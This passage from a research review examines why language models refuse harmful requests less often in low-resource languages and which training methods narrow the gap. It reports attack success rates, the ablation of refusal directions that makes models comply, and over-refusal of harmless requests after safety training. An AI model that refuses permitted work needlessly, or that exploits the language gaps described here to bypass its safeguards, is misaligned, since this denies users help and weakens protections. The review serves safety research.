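| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7% | 99.8% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5% | – | – | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0% | 99.1% | 43% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9% | 97.7% | 41% | 0.046 |

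Belarusian behaved much like English, perhaps because it is close to Russian, which has far more text. In Tajik and Bashkir, adding the English direction made the model refuse more than half of the harmful requests, compared with about a tenth before. The model could therefore refuse in these languages, but it needed the added direction to do so often.

Directions found in Bashkir and Tajik were much less useful for controlling refusal. Removing the Bashkir direction barely affected English, where the share of requests not refused rose from 4.9% to 5.9%. In Bashkir itself, it made the model refuse more often instead of less. Removing the Tajik direction had a large effect in Belarusian, where the share not refused rose from 24.7% to 71.9%. Ivanova's conclusion that directions from languages like these don't reliably control refusal anywhere is therefore too strong for Tajik.

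The Bashkir direction was also most similar to the English one at layers 35 to 40, but Ivanova ran the main tests at layer 30. The model may have a similar signal in Bashkir that appears in layers too late for it to have its usual effect.

These figures probably overstate the danger in the weakest languages, since any reply that isn't a refusal counts as compliance, even nonsense. In Belarusian, the model failed to refuse 24.7% of harmful requests, but its attack success rate was only about 16%. The translations are another weakness. Ivanova checked the Bashkir ones knowing Russian, Turkish and Persian but not Bashkir.

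### Are harmful requests harder to tell apart?

If the direction is much the same in many languages, something else must explain why models refuse less often in some of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the hidden states of harmful and harmless requests overlap more outside English. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reports that harmful requests were significantly less separated from harmless ones in low-resource languages than in English, and that this shortfall correlated strongly with attack success.

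Ivanova found a similar pattern, with silhouette scores generally lower in the languages where the model refused least. But the scores in Wang and colleagues' own study don't fit this pattern. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.317 in Yoruba and 0.218 in German, although it failed to refuse 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Yoruba also scored higher than German, Thai and Chinese in Qwen2.5 7B.

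Wang and colleagues explain that the harmful Yoruba requests were tightly packed. A silhouette score rises when each group is tightly packed as well as when the groups are far apart, so it can be fairly high even when the groups are close together. The link between separation and safety therefore depends on how researchers measure separation.

The ICML paper also reports that further training with English as a guide increased safety in low-resource languages and brought attack success close to zero. Later training may therefore be able to correct weak separation even if it begins in pretraining.

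### Four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found that English and low-resource languages have much less in common. They built LoDNA, a set of harmful requests in Twi (a language of Ghana), Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Each request has a literal translation, corrected by native speakers, and a version rewritten for the local culture.

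Their main measure is the share of the English refusal direction that remains in another language. They compute a direction for each language in the same way, then calculate

retained share = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)

In the two-number example, the English direction was (4, 0). If the Hausa direction were (0.4, 3), the retained share would be 1.6 divided by 16, or 10%. Harmful and harmless Hausa requests would differ a good deal, but mostly in a way unrelated to refusal in English. The table shows the results for the literal translations at layer 16.

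| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |

Eleven of the 12 results are below 10%, and the exception is Swahili in Llama. Native speakers who read the models' replies also found that Llama refused comparatively well in Swahili. Six results are negative, which means that harmful requests scored lower than harmless ones along the English direction. Culturally adapting the requests changed no retained share by more than about 3 points, so the main difficulty in these models was the language itself and not the local references.

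The study has no comparison with a language such as Thai or Arabic, so it is hard to judge how low these figures are. Oppong and colleagues say that no suitable comparison exists among open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. But in the tests by Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B refused about 90% of harmful requests in Thai and 94% in Arabic. Testing either language would have shown the retained share when safety training carries over.

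Measuring at one layer could also miss a signal that appears at another, as seems to have happened with Bashkir. The models split Amharic words into many small tokens, which may have distorted the hidden states before any safety mechanism acted on them.

The retained shares also don't predict refusals well. Oppong and colleagues estimated how likely the models were to begin a reply with a standard refusal phrase. The average was about 1%. Hausa had the highest figure (3.6%), although its retained shares were all close to zero, and Swahili had only 0.2%, despite its strong result in Llama. The measure covers only a list of set phrases, so a model that refused in other words, or in an unexpected language, would score low. There is no English figure for comparison.

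### Recognised but not refused

Aziz and colleagues argue that models usually have the second fault, in which they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but don't refuse them. They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in 23 languages. Six were low-resource by their share of web text: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Qwen refused 85.6% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 28.8% in low-resource ones, while Gemma refused 94.5% and 70.3%.

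The researchers computed one direction from ten high-resource languages and scored requests in the other languages along it. They then measured how often a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which would be 50% by chance. Most languages were above 85%, and even the weakest low-resource results were far better than chance. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower than those in high-resource languages, so fewer reached the level at which the models refuse.

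A model can be good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and still refuse few of the harmful ones. Suppose, for example, that scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, harmless requests average 0 in every language, and the model refuses anything above 2.

| | Average score of harmful requests | Harmful request scores higher than a harmless one | Harmful requests refused |
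|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource language | 4.0 | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| Low-resource language | 1.5 | 85.6% | 30.9% |

The example also shows that the ICML paper and Aziz and colleagues can both be right. Harmful and harmless requests are closer together in the low-resource language but still fairly easy to tell apart.

Aziz and colleagues restored many refusals in low-resource languages by adding the high-resource direction to the hidden states, although they had to add more of it than in high-resource languages. The remaining failures differed between models. Among the harmful requests that Qwen still answered, a classifier applied to its hidden states had correctly identified 67.8% as harmful, so recognizing harm was not the main obstacle. In Gemma, the classifier had identified only 6.3%.

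These models may not recognise harm as such. The harmful requests came from collections of dangerous instructions and the harmless ones from a collection of ordinary tasks, so a model could separate the two by topic, for example by detecting words for weapons or drugs. A harder test would pair the question about getting into a neighbour's house unnoticed with one about keeping burglars out of it.

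The results also conflict with those from LoDNA. Both studies tested Swahili and Amharic in Qwen2.5, at neighbouring layers. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests usually scored higher along the high-resource direction, while Oppong and colleagues found that they scored slightly lower along the English direction. The studies used different requests and built their directions from different languages. Nobody has run both methods on the same data.

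Two other pieces of evidence favour the explanation that the model has the relevant knowledge but fails to use it. Oppong and colleagues describe Mistral following a harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so a lack of Swahili can't explain that failure. *LASA* (2026) reports that in a model's middle layers, harmful requests in English and Swahili form one cluster and harmless requests in both languages form another. It attributes the safety gap to alignment training that favours high-resource languages, even though the model's understanding is largely shared between languages. However, the clusters come from a two-dimensional map of the hidden states, which can distort distances.

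The problem in Hausa seems to be different. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that alignment transfers the decision about what to refuse more easily than the ability to express it in good Hausa. Qwen2.5 7B seemed safe in their tests mainly because it couldn't write fluent Hausa. More Hausa text in pretraining would be an obvious way to improve its fluency.

Nearly all of these studies examine models only after alignment training, so they can't show which stage created the differences. *The Hidden Space of Safety* (2025) does compare hidden states before and after alignment in seven models, and finds large disparities between languages. But uneven results from alignment could still reflect what each model learned about a language in pretraining. To separate the two stages, researchers would need to vary the pretraining data while keeping the alignment training the same, as the ALMA test tried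 to do.

### The strongest version of the claim

Lucas and colleagues make the strongest claim in their ICML 2026 position paper. They call pretraining the "primary structural mechanism" behind the gap and argue that alignment alone cannot compensate for missing pretraining data. They rely on the same Llama 2 results, including the reward model's near-chance performance, and conclude that developers should build in safety earlier.

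The argument has real strengths. Near-chance reward models have since turned up in other low-resource languages, and a developer who ran RLHF with one would indeed get little from it. Lucas and colleagues also accept that there are other causes, such as scarce SFT data and the way models split words into tokens. They name three findings that would refute them:

- a reward model trained only on high-resource languages does equally well in the low-resource tiers of M-REWARDBENCH;
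- xRLHF matches the gains from safety context distillation, a method from the Aya project, without any change to pretraining;
- better tokenization alone closes the gap in reward model accuracy.

This position paper is more specific than most, but its first test cannot be run at present because NLLB classes every language in M-REWARDBENCH as high-resource. The second test depends on safety context distillation being a pretraining method, but the Aya project applied it during fine-tuning.

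A weak reward model also can't explain the whole gap. SFT doesn't use a reward model, yet xSFT left a gap of 13.2 points, slightly wider than the 12.0 points after xRLHF.

The narrower gap after xRLHF also counts against the claim by Lucas and colleagues that gaps widen steadily as alignment methods become more sophisticated. Their supporting ratios don't rise steadily either, since the lowest is for Meta's chat model, which had the most extensive training. The paper also has less independent support than it seems to, because the 2.4% improvement it credits to Dang and colleagues matches the xRLHF result of Shen and colleagues.

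### A test with English dialects

Lucas and colleagues also ran their own experiment, using English dialects in place of low-resource languages. Dialects share most of their pretraining text with standard American English, so any difference in results is less likely to come from bad translation or an unfamiliar script. The researchers tested 20 safety classifiers, models that label text as harmful or harmless, on 50 dialects.

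Without further training, the best classifier was right 82.8% of the time in standard American English and 67.1% of the time on average in the dialects, a gap of 15.7 points. The worst result was 55.6%, in White Zimbabwean English. Putting eight worked examples in the prompt cut the average gap to 1.8 points, but accuracy in standard American English fell to 67.7%. That implies a dialect average of about 66%, slightly lower than before, so the gap narrowed because accuracy fell more in standard American English than in the dialects.

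SFT on dialect data did far better, raising accuracy to 97.4% and reducing the gap to at most 0.2 points. However, the share of harmful texts that the classifiers missed was still 5.6 to 6.4 points higher in six of the 50 dialects: urban and rural African American English, Chicano English, Jamaican English, Nigerian English and a variety of Fiji English. This difference is hard to see in the overall average because it affects so few dialects.

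Lucas and colleagues cite the remaining difference as support for their claim that alignment can't fully make up for what pretraining left out. But ordinary fine-tuning removed nearly all of the accuracy gap, which is more than their argument would lead one to expect. They also say that the design isolates "the alignment objective itself" as the source of the disparity, because the dialects share so much pretraining text. If so, the remaining difference can't also be evidence that pretraining caused the disparity.

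The missed harms leave speakers of those dialects with less protection. They could come from scarce pretraining text, too few harmful examples in those dialects during fine-tuning, or a cut-off score that suits other dialects better. Repeating the SFT with more harmful examples from the six dialects would help separate these explanations. Even a clear result would be of little use for understanding Hausa or Igbo, because a classifier trained on billions of words of English starts with a lot of knowledge about every English dialect.

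## Which changes to training narrow the gap?

Several changes to alignment training have narrowed the safety gap between high- and low-resource languages in open models with up to 9 billion parameters. In the best results, the gap on MultiJail fell from more than 20 points to about 3. Some methods change the training data, some change the objective, and some change only the parts of a model that seem to control refusal. They work least well in languages the model can hardly write. Most of the evidence on needless refusals comes from English or from very broad averages.

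### Safer training data

*Aya Model* (2024) describes an early remedy, safety context distillation. A teacher model receives harmful requests, machine-translated into many languages, with a preamble that prompts it to refuse. It writes a new refusal for each request, so nobody has to write refusal templates by hand. A second model is then trained on the same requests and refusals without the preamble, so that it learns to refuse without one. *Aya Model* uses these refusals "for model finetuning", so any success is evidence of what SFT can do without new pretraining.

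A newer method, from the Swiss group behind the open Apertus models, deals with a practical obstacle: language models often refuse to translate harmful requests. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, a language model first replaces the dangerous words with blanks. The burglary question might become "How can I get into [place] without [person] knowing?" The model translates this harmless template, then fills the blanks in three ways:

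- with generic harmful details, such as a jewellery shop and its guard;
- with harmless details, such as the living room and the children, for a parent hiding presents;
- with local groups, events or institutions from a list made for each language.

The method turned 2,500 English requests into more than a million in 44 languages, and other language models checked the results. Native or fluent speakers of 11 languages reviewed a sample and rated its wording 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones.

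The researchers trained several small models with SFT on refusals, helpful answers to harmless requests and general instructions. They then applied DPO to pairs of answers from the fine-tuned model itself. The table shows average results on test requests in many languages, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems in English.

| Model and training | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused | Maths accuracy |
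|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B, original chat version | 10.3% | 10.3% | 63.3% |
| Apertus-8B, SFT | 3.0% | 13.4% | 50.3% |
| Apertus-8B, SFT then DPO | 1.4% | 6.3% | 51.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B, original chat version | 21.5% | 2.7% | 83.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B, SFT | 4.3% | 28.4% | 75.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B, SFT then DPO | 2.9% | 19.8% | 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original chat version | 15.9% | 4.5% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 1.7% | 14.1% | 67.9% |
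| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT then DPO | 2.0% | 5.3% | 68.5% |

The attack success rate averaged only 1.4% across languages, so most languages can't differ much, although one or two could have much higher rates. Safety also improved almost as much in languages absent from the training data as in those it covered.

However, all three models lost 7 to 16 points in maths, and Olmo refused seven times as many harmless requests as before. The true rate of needless refusals may be lower, since the human checkers disagreed with a third of the "harmless" labels. As in the Hausa study, adding DPO after SFT reduced these refusals.

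Data from native speakers could cover dangers that translated English requests miss. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes three projects that point this way:

- CultureGuard used native speakers to validate generated data in nine languages, and its model did better outside English than models trained on translated English data.
- SEALGuard combined translated requests with locally sourced ones from Southeast Asia and outperformed Meta's LlamaGuard.
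- LionGuard 2, made for Singapore, got worse when its developers added plainly translated training data.

All three are safety classifiers, so they don't show how far such data would narrow the gap in a chat model's own refusals.

Careful filtering may matter as much as where the data comes from. According to the same review, Paul and colleagues (2025) aligned a model in Hindi with 40,000 filtered translations and did at least as well as with 200,000 unfiltered ones. The review also says that training on refusals from o1-mini made some models less safe because some of those refusals were ambiguous, and that removing the ambiguous ones reduced the loss of safety.

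### MPO: making other languages match English

Translated preference pairs are often of poor quality in low-resource languages, and DPO learns from them directly. In *MPO* (multilingual reward gap optimization), Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to rely less on these pairs by using the model's behaviour in English as a target.

The "reward gap" measures how strongly a model prefers a safe answer, y⁺, to an unsafe one, y⁻, in one language:

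RG = (1/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺ | x) − (1/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻ | x)

|y| is the number of tokens in an answer, so each term is an average log-probability per token. Without this averaging, a short refusal would usually get a higher log-probability than a long list of instructions just because it is shorter.

Suppose that for the burglary question in English, the refusal averages −0.5 per token and the list of ways in averages −2.0, a reward gap of 1.5. In Hausa, the refusal might average −1.9 and the list −2.0, a gap of 0.1. In Llama 3.1 8B, the actual average gap was 1.58 in English, 0.05 in Swahili and 0.04 in Bengali, and attack success was generally higher where the gap was smaller.

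MPO trains on the same request in both languages and minimises

loss = (β · RG_target − RG_English)² + ‖h − h_ref‖²

RG_English comes from the original model and stays fixed during training. With β at 1, the first term in the Hausa example starts at (0.1 − 1.5)², or 1.96, and reaches zero when the Hausa gap is also 1.5. DPO's loss, by contrast, keeps falling as the preference grows. The second term compares h, the model's hidden state for the English request, with h_ref, the original model's hidden state for the same request, to preserve the model's English abilities.

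Zhao and colleagues used only 100 English preference pairs, which they translated into six languages with Google Translate. The table shows attack success rates on MultiJail. The averages are calculated from the published results, with English and Chinese as the high-resource languages and Bengali and Swahili as the low-resource ones.

| Model and training | High-resource | Low-resource | Gap (points) | Worst language |
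|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 17.5% | 43.7% | 26.2 | Korean, 52.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 11.3% | 35.6% | 24.3 | Swahili, 39.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | 4.8% | 30.0% | 25.2 | Swahili, 37.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MPO | 1.6% | 11.6% | 10.0 | Bengali, 12.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 6.0% | 17.5% | 11.4 | Bengali, 20.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, SFT | 3.7% | 17.8% | 14.1 | Bengali, 23.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, DPO | 4.8% | 18.6% | 13.8 | Bengali, 23.8% |
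| Gemma 2 9B, MPO | 2.7% | 12.2% | 9.5 | Bengali, 16.5% |

SFT and DPO barely changed the gap in Llama and widened it in Gemma, while MPO narrowed it in both. But the relative gap in Llama grew even with MPO. Attacks succeeded 2.5 times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones before training, and 7.3 times as often after MPO.

The model's safety depended heavily on the choice of target language. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the English gap with the Bengali one, Llama's average attack success rate rose from 31.9% to 58.2%. MPO can therefore spread weak safeguards as well as strong ones. Removing the per-token averaging also made the model less safe than before training, with an average attack success rate of 45.1%.

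MPO had little effect on ability. Llama's average score in languages other than English fell by 0.7 points on a knowledge test and rose by 4.5 points on a maths test. These tests contain few harmless questions that sound dangerous, so they are a poor measure of needless refusals.

### Self-distillation: the model as its own teacher

MPO still needs a safe and an unsafe answer to every training request, whereas Qin and colleagues' multilingual self-distillation needs only the requests, in English and in other languages.

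The method uses two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher. The student is given only the burglary question in a language such as Bengali. The teacher is given the Bengali question, its English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. This extra input makes the teacher more likely to identify the request as harmful and refuse. Training then adjusts the student so that its next-token probabilities move closer to the teacher's, while the teacher stays fixed.

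Some tokens matter more than others, so the method gives each a weight:

w = (1 − H / log K) · (1 − p)

H is the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the teacher's K most likely tokens, with K set at 32, and p is the student's probability for the teacher's first choice. If the teacher is nearly certain that the next word should begin a refusal, the first factor might be 0.9. The weight is then 0.72 if the student gives that word a probability of 20%, but only 0.045 if the student already gives it 95%. Llama 3's average attack success rate on MultiJail fell from 21.2% to 3.3% without weighting and to 2.0% with it, so weighting accounts for a small part of the improvement.

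The method has an offline version, in which the student trains on answers written by the teacher, and an online version, in which it trains on its own answers and the teacher evaluates them token by token. On MultiJail, the online version was safer on average for three of the four models and practically tied for the fourth. This is some evidence in favour of online training, although the method doesn't use a reward model.

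The table compares the online version with MPO, which Qin and colleagues retrained on their own data. The training data included Bengali but not Swahili or Javanese. The gap is again calculated from each language's MultiJail results, and the last two columns show attack success rates.

| Model | Training | Gap (points) | Swahili | Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 42.8 | 99.0% | 15.6% |
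| | MPO | 30.6 | 56.5% | 31.4% |
| | Self-distillation | 12.1 | 33.3% | 3.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B | None | 34.5 | 94.9% | 19.7% |
| | MPO | 33.2 | 72.4% | 22.9% |
| | Self-distillation | 28.4 | 67.6% | 16.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | None | 24.1 | 32.1% | 9.5% |
| | MPO | 21.2 | 26.7% | 10.8% |
| | Self-distillation | 2.9 | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 28.6 | 69.5% | 39.4% |
| | MPO | 12.2 | 14.9% | 22.2% |
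| | Self-distillation | 2.7 | 4.1% | 5.1% |

Self-distillation made all four models safer in both languages. MPO made three of them less safe in Javanese and raised Llama 3's attack success rate in Bengali from 14.0% to 22.2%, even though Bengali was in the training data. MPO's good results in its own paper may therefore depend on the model and data. Developers of a new method may also tune rival methods less carefully, though Qin and colleagues searched the same range of settings for each method.

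Most of the Qwen models' remaining Swahili failures are invalid answers. In Qwen-2.5, for example, 27.6% of replies were invalid and 5.7% were unsafe. Without the same breakdown for the original models, it isn't clear whether the improvement came from fewer harmful answers, more coherent Swahili or both.

Self-distillation did little damage to general ability. Llama 3 kept its score of 48.2% on the MMMLU knowledge test, whereas SFT cut it to 17.7%. This seems to depend on the kind of help the teacher gets. When the researchers gave the teacher a ready-made refusal instead of the English question and instruction, Llama 3's score fell to 18.6%. They suggest that the student had learned a shortcut instead of how to judge requests.

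The method can't create safeguards that a model lacks in English, and bad translations of the requests can mislead the teacher. Qin and colleagues also caution that the teacher may refuse harmless requests, and the student would learn to refuse them too.

### Editing the weights directly

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, calculate a change to the model in one step rather than through the repeated adjustments of ordinary training. They first look for "safety neurons", units in the model that respond very differently to harmful and harmless requests. High-resource languages tend to share many of these neurons, while low-resource languages share fewer.

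Suppose one of these neurons has an activation of 5 for the burglary question in English and 2 in Bengali. The edit should add 3 for harmful Bengali requests and nothing for harmless ones. For all the selected neurons in a layer, the method finds the change in weights, ΔW, that minimises

‖X_harm ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_safe ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

X_harm and X_safe contain the layer's inputs for harmful and harmless requests, and D contains the missing activation (3 in the example). The first term brings harmful requests closer to the English pattern, the second discourages changes to harmless ones, and the third keeps the edit small. A separate limit on the complexity of ΔW prevents it from fitting the few examples too closely. The problem has an exact solution that a computer can calculate directly.

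Liang and colleagues tested the edit on 313 harmful requests machine-translated from English, and used another language model to count the unsafe replies. Before the edit, both models below gave more unsafe replies in Bengali than in any other reported language.

| Model and method | English | Bengali | Hebrew | Gap between Bengali and English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 6 | 110 | 39 | 33.2 points |
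| Llama-3.2-3B, edit | 4 | 65 | 46 | 19.5 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MPO | 4 | 91 | 36 | 27.8 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MPO and edit | 2 | 58 | 36 | 17.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 16 | 98 | 48 | 26.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, edit | 3 | 60 | 24 | 18.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MPO | 6 | 25 | 17 | 6.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MPO and edit | 0 | 11 | 11 | 3.5 points |

With the edit alone, about a fifth of the Bengali requests still got unsafe replies, and Llama became slightly less safe in Hebrew. The edit seems more useful as an addition to MPO than as a replacement. Knowledge and maths scores fell by less than half a point in these two models, but Qwen2.5-3B lost 2.3 points on the knowledge test. As with MPO, these tests wouldn't show whether the model had begun to refuse harmless questions in Bengali.

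### Training only the safety pathways

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, look for both safety neurons and the connections between them. They link two neurons in neighbouring layers if both tend to be active on harmful requests, or if changing the first noticeably changes the second. The resulting chains are a language's "safety pathways", and those that also appear in English are its shared pathways.

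The researchers tested whether the shared pathways matter by replacing the pathways' activations with their averages for harmless requests. On AdvBench-x, a set of translated harmful requests, the success rate of non-English attacks on Qwen3-8B rose from 32.5% to 91.7%. It was 32.3% when they did the same to an equal number of random pathways.

The method uses SFT on English refusals and their translations, but updates only the parameters on the English safety pathways, which make up less than 1% of the model. The published MultiJail rates imply that the gap between high- and low-resource languages fell from 26.2 points to 6.0 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 11.4 to 2.1 in Gemma 2 9B, using the same languages as the MPO table. After training, Bengali had the worst rate in both models, at 10.8% in Llama and 4.1% in Gemma.

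These improvements may be overstated. The rates for the original models, SFT, DPO and MPO are identical to those in the paper by Zhao and colleagues, so Miao and colleagues probably copied them. When Miao and colleagues tested the original Gemma themselves in a separate experiment, its attack success rate in Bengali was 13.0%, well below the 20.3% in their main comparison. If their scoring is more lenient than that of Zhao and colleagues, it accounts for part of the apparent gain.

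That separate experiment still supports the method. When the researchers left Bengali out of the training data, Gemma's rate in Bengali fell from 13.0% to 7.3%. Across five languages left out one at a time, the average rate fell from 10.1% to 3.9%.

It is less clear that choosing the right pathways matters much. Ordinary LoRA training achieved the same average as pathway training in Gemma (2.5%) and nearly the same in Llama (5.9% with LoRA, 5.0% with pathway training). The difference was large only in Qwen3-8B (24.9% with LoRA, 8.3% with pathway training). But the paper gives two very different starting rates for that model on MultiJail, 15.2% and 28.1%. It says these averages cover different sets of languages, yet it reports the same 8.3% after pathway training for both.

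General ability hardly changed. On XSTest, a set of harmless English questions that sound dangerous, the refusal rate fell in Gemma and Llama but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3-8B. The models refused fewer than 1% of ordinary knowledge questions in several languages. Neither test covers harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in Bengali or Swahili.

### When English is a poor guide

MPO, self-distillation, weight editing and pathway training all carry a model's English behaviour into other languages. This makes sense when a model understands a harmful request in Swahili but doesn't connect it with refusing. Miao and colleagues describe a model that correctly answers a general-knowledge question in a language, then complies with a harmful request in the same language.

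The approach helps less when the model barely knows the language. In self-distillation, the teacher must write its answer in the student's language, so a model with poor Hausa would be training on its own poor Hausa. The results for Qwen-3 in Swahili already show this limit. Apart from the template method, these remedies have also been tested in few languages, mostly Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The NLLB project classes Bengali and Swahili as high-resource.

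English is also not always the safest language to copy. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Llama-3.3-70B gave harmful answers to 13.0% of the original English requests and 5.3% of the translated versions. For Qwen2.5, Zhao and colleagues got better results with Chinese as the target. Developers therefore need to test a model in several languages before choosing one as the target.

Even good English safeguards may not fit everywhere. Zhao and colleagues defend the transfer by arguing that safety rules are universal, citing the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. That argument is reasonable for bomb-making, but recognising many other dangers takes local knowledge. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* cites work by Inuwa-Dutse (2025) in which a model answering in Hausa presented toxic local products as safe for people. If the model also fails to identify a product as toxic in English,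 copying its English behaviour can't correct the mistake.

The template study suggests how much translated data can miss. With the wording held fixed, requests with generic details and those with local details drew harmful answers about equally often. But of the underlying requests that drew a harmful answer in at least one version, fewer than half did so in both. A developer who tested only the generic versions would have missed many of the failures that appeared when the request named a real local group or institution.
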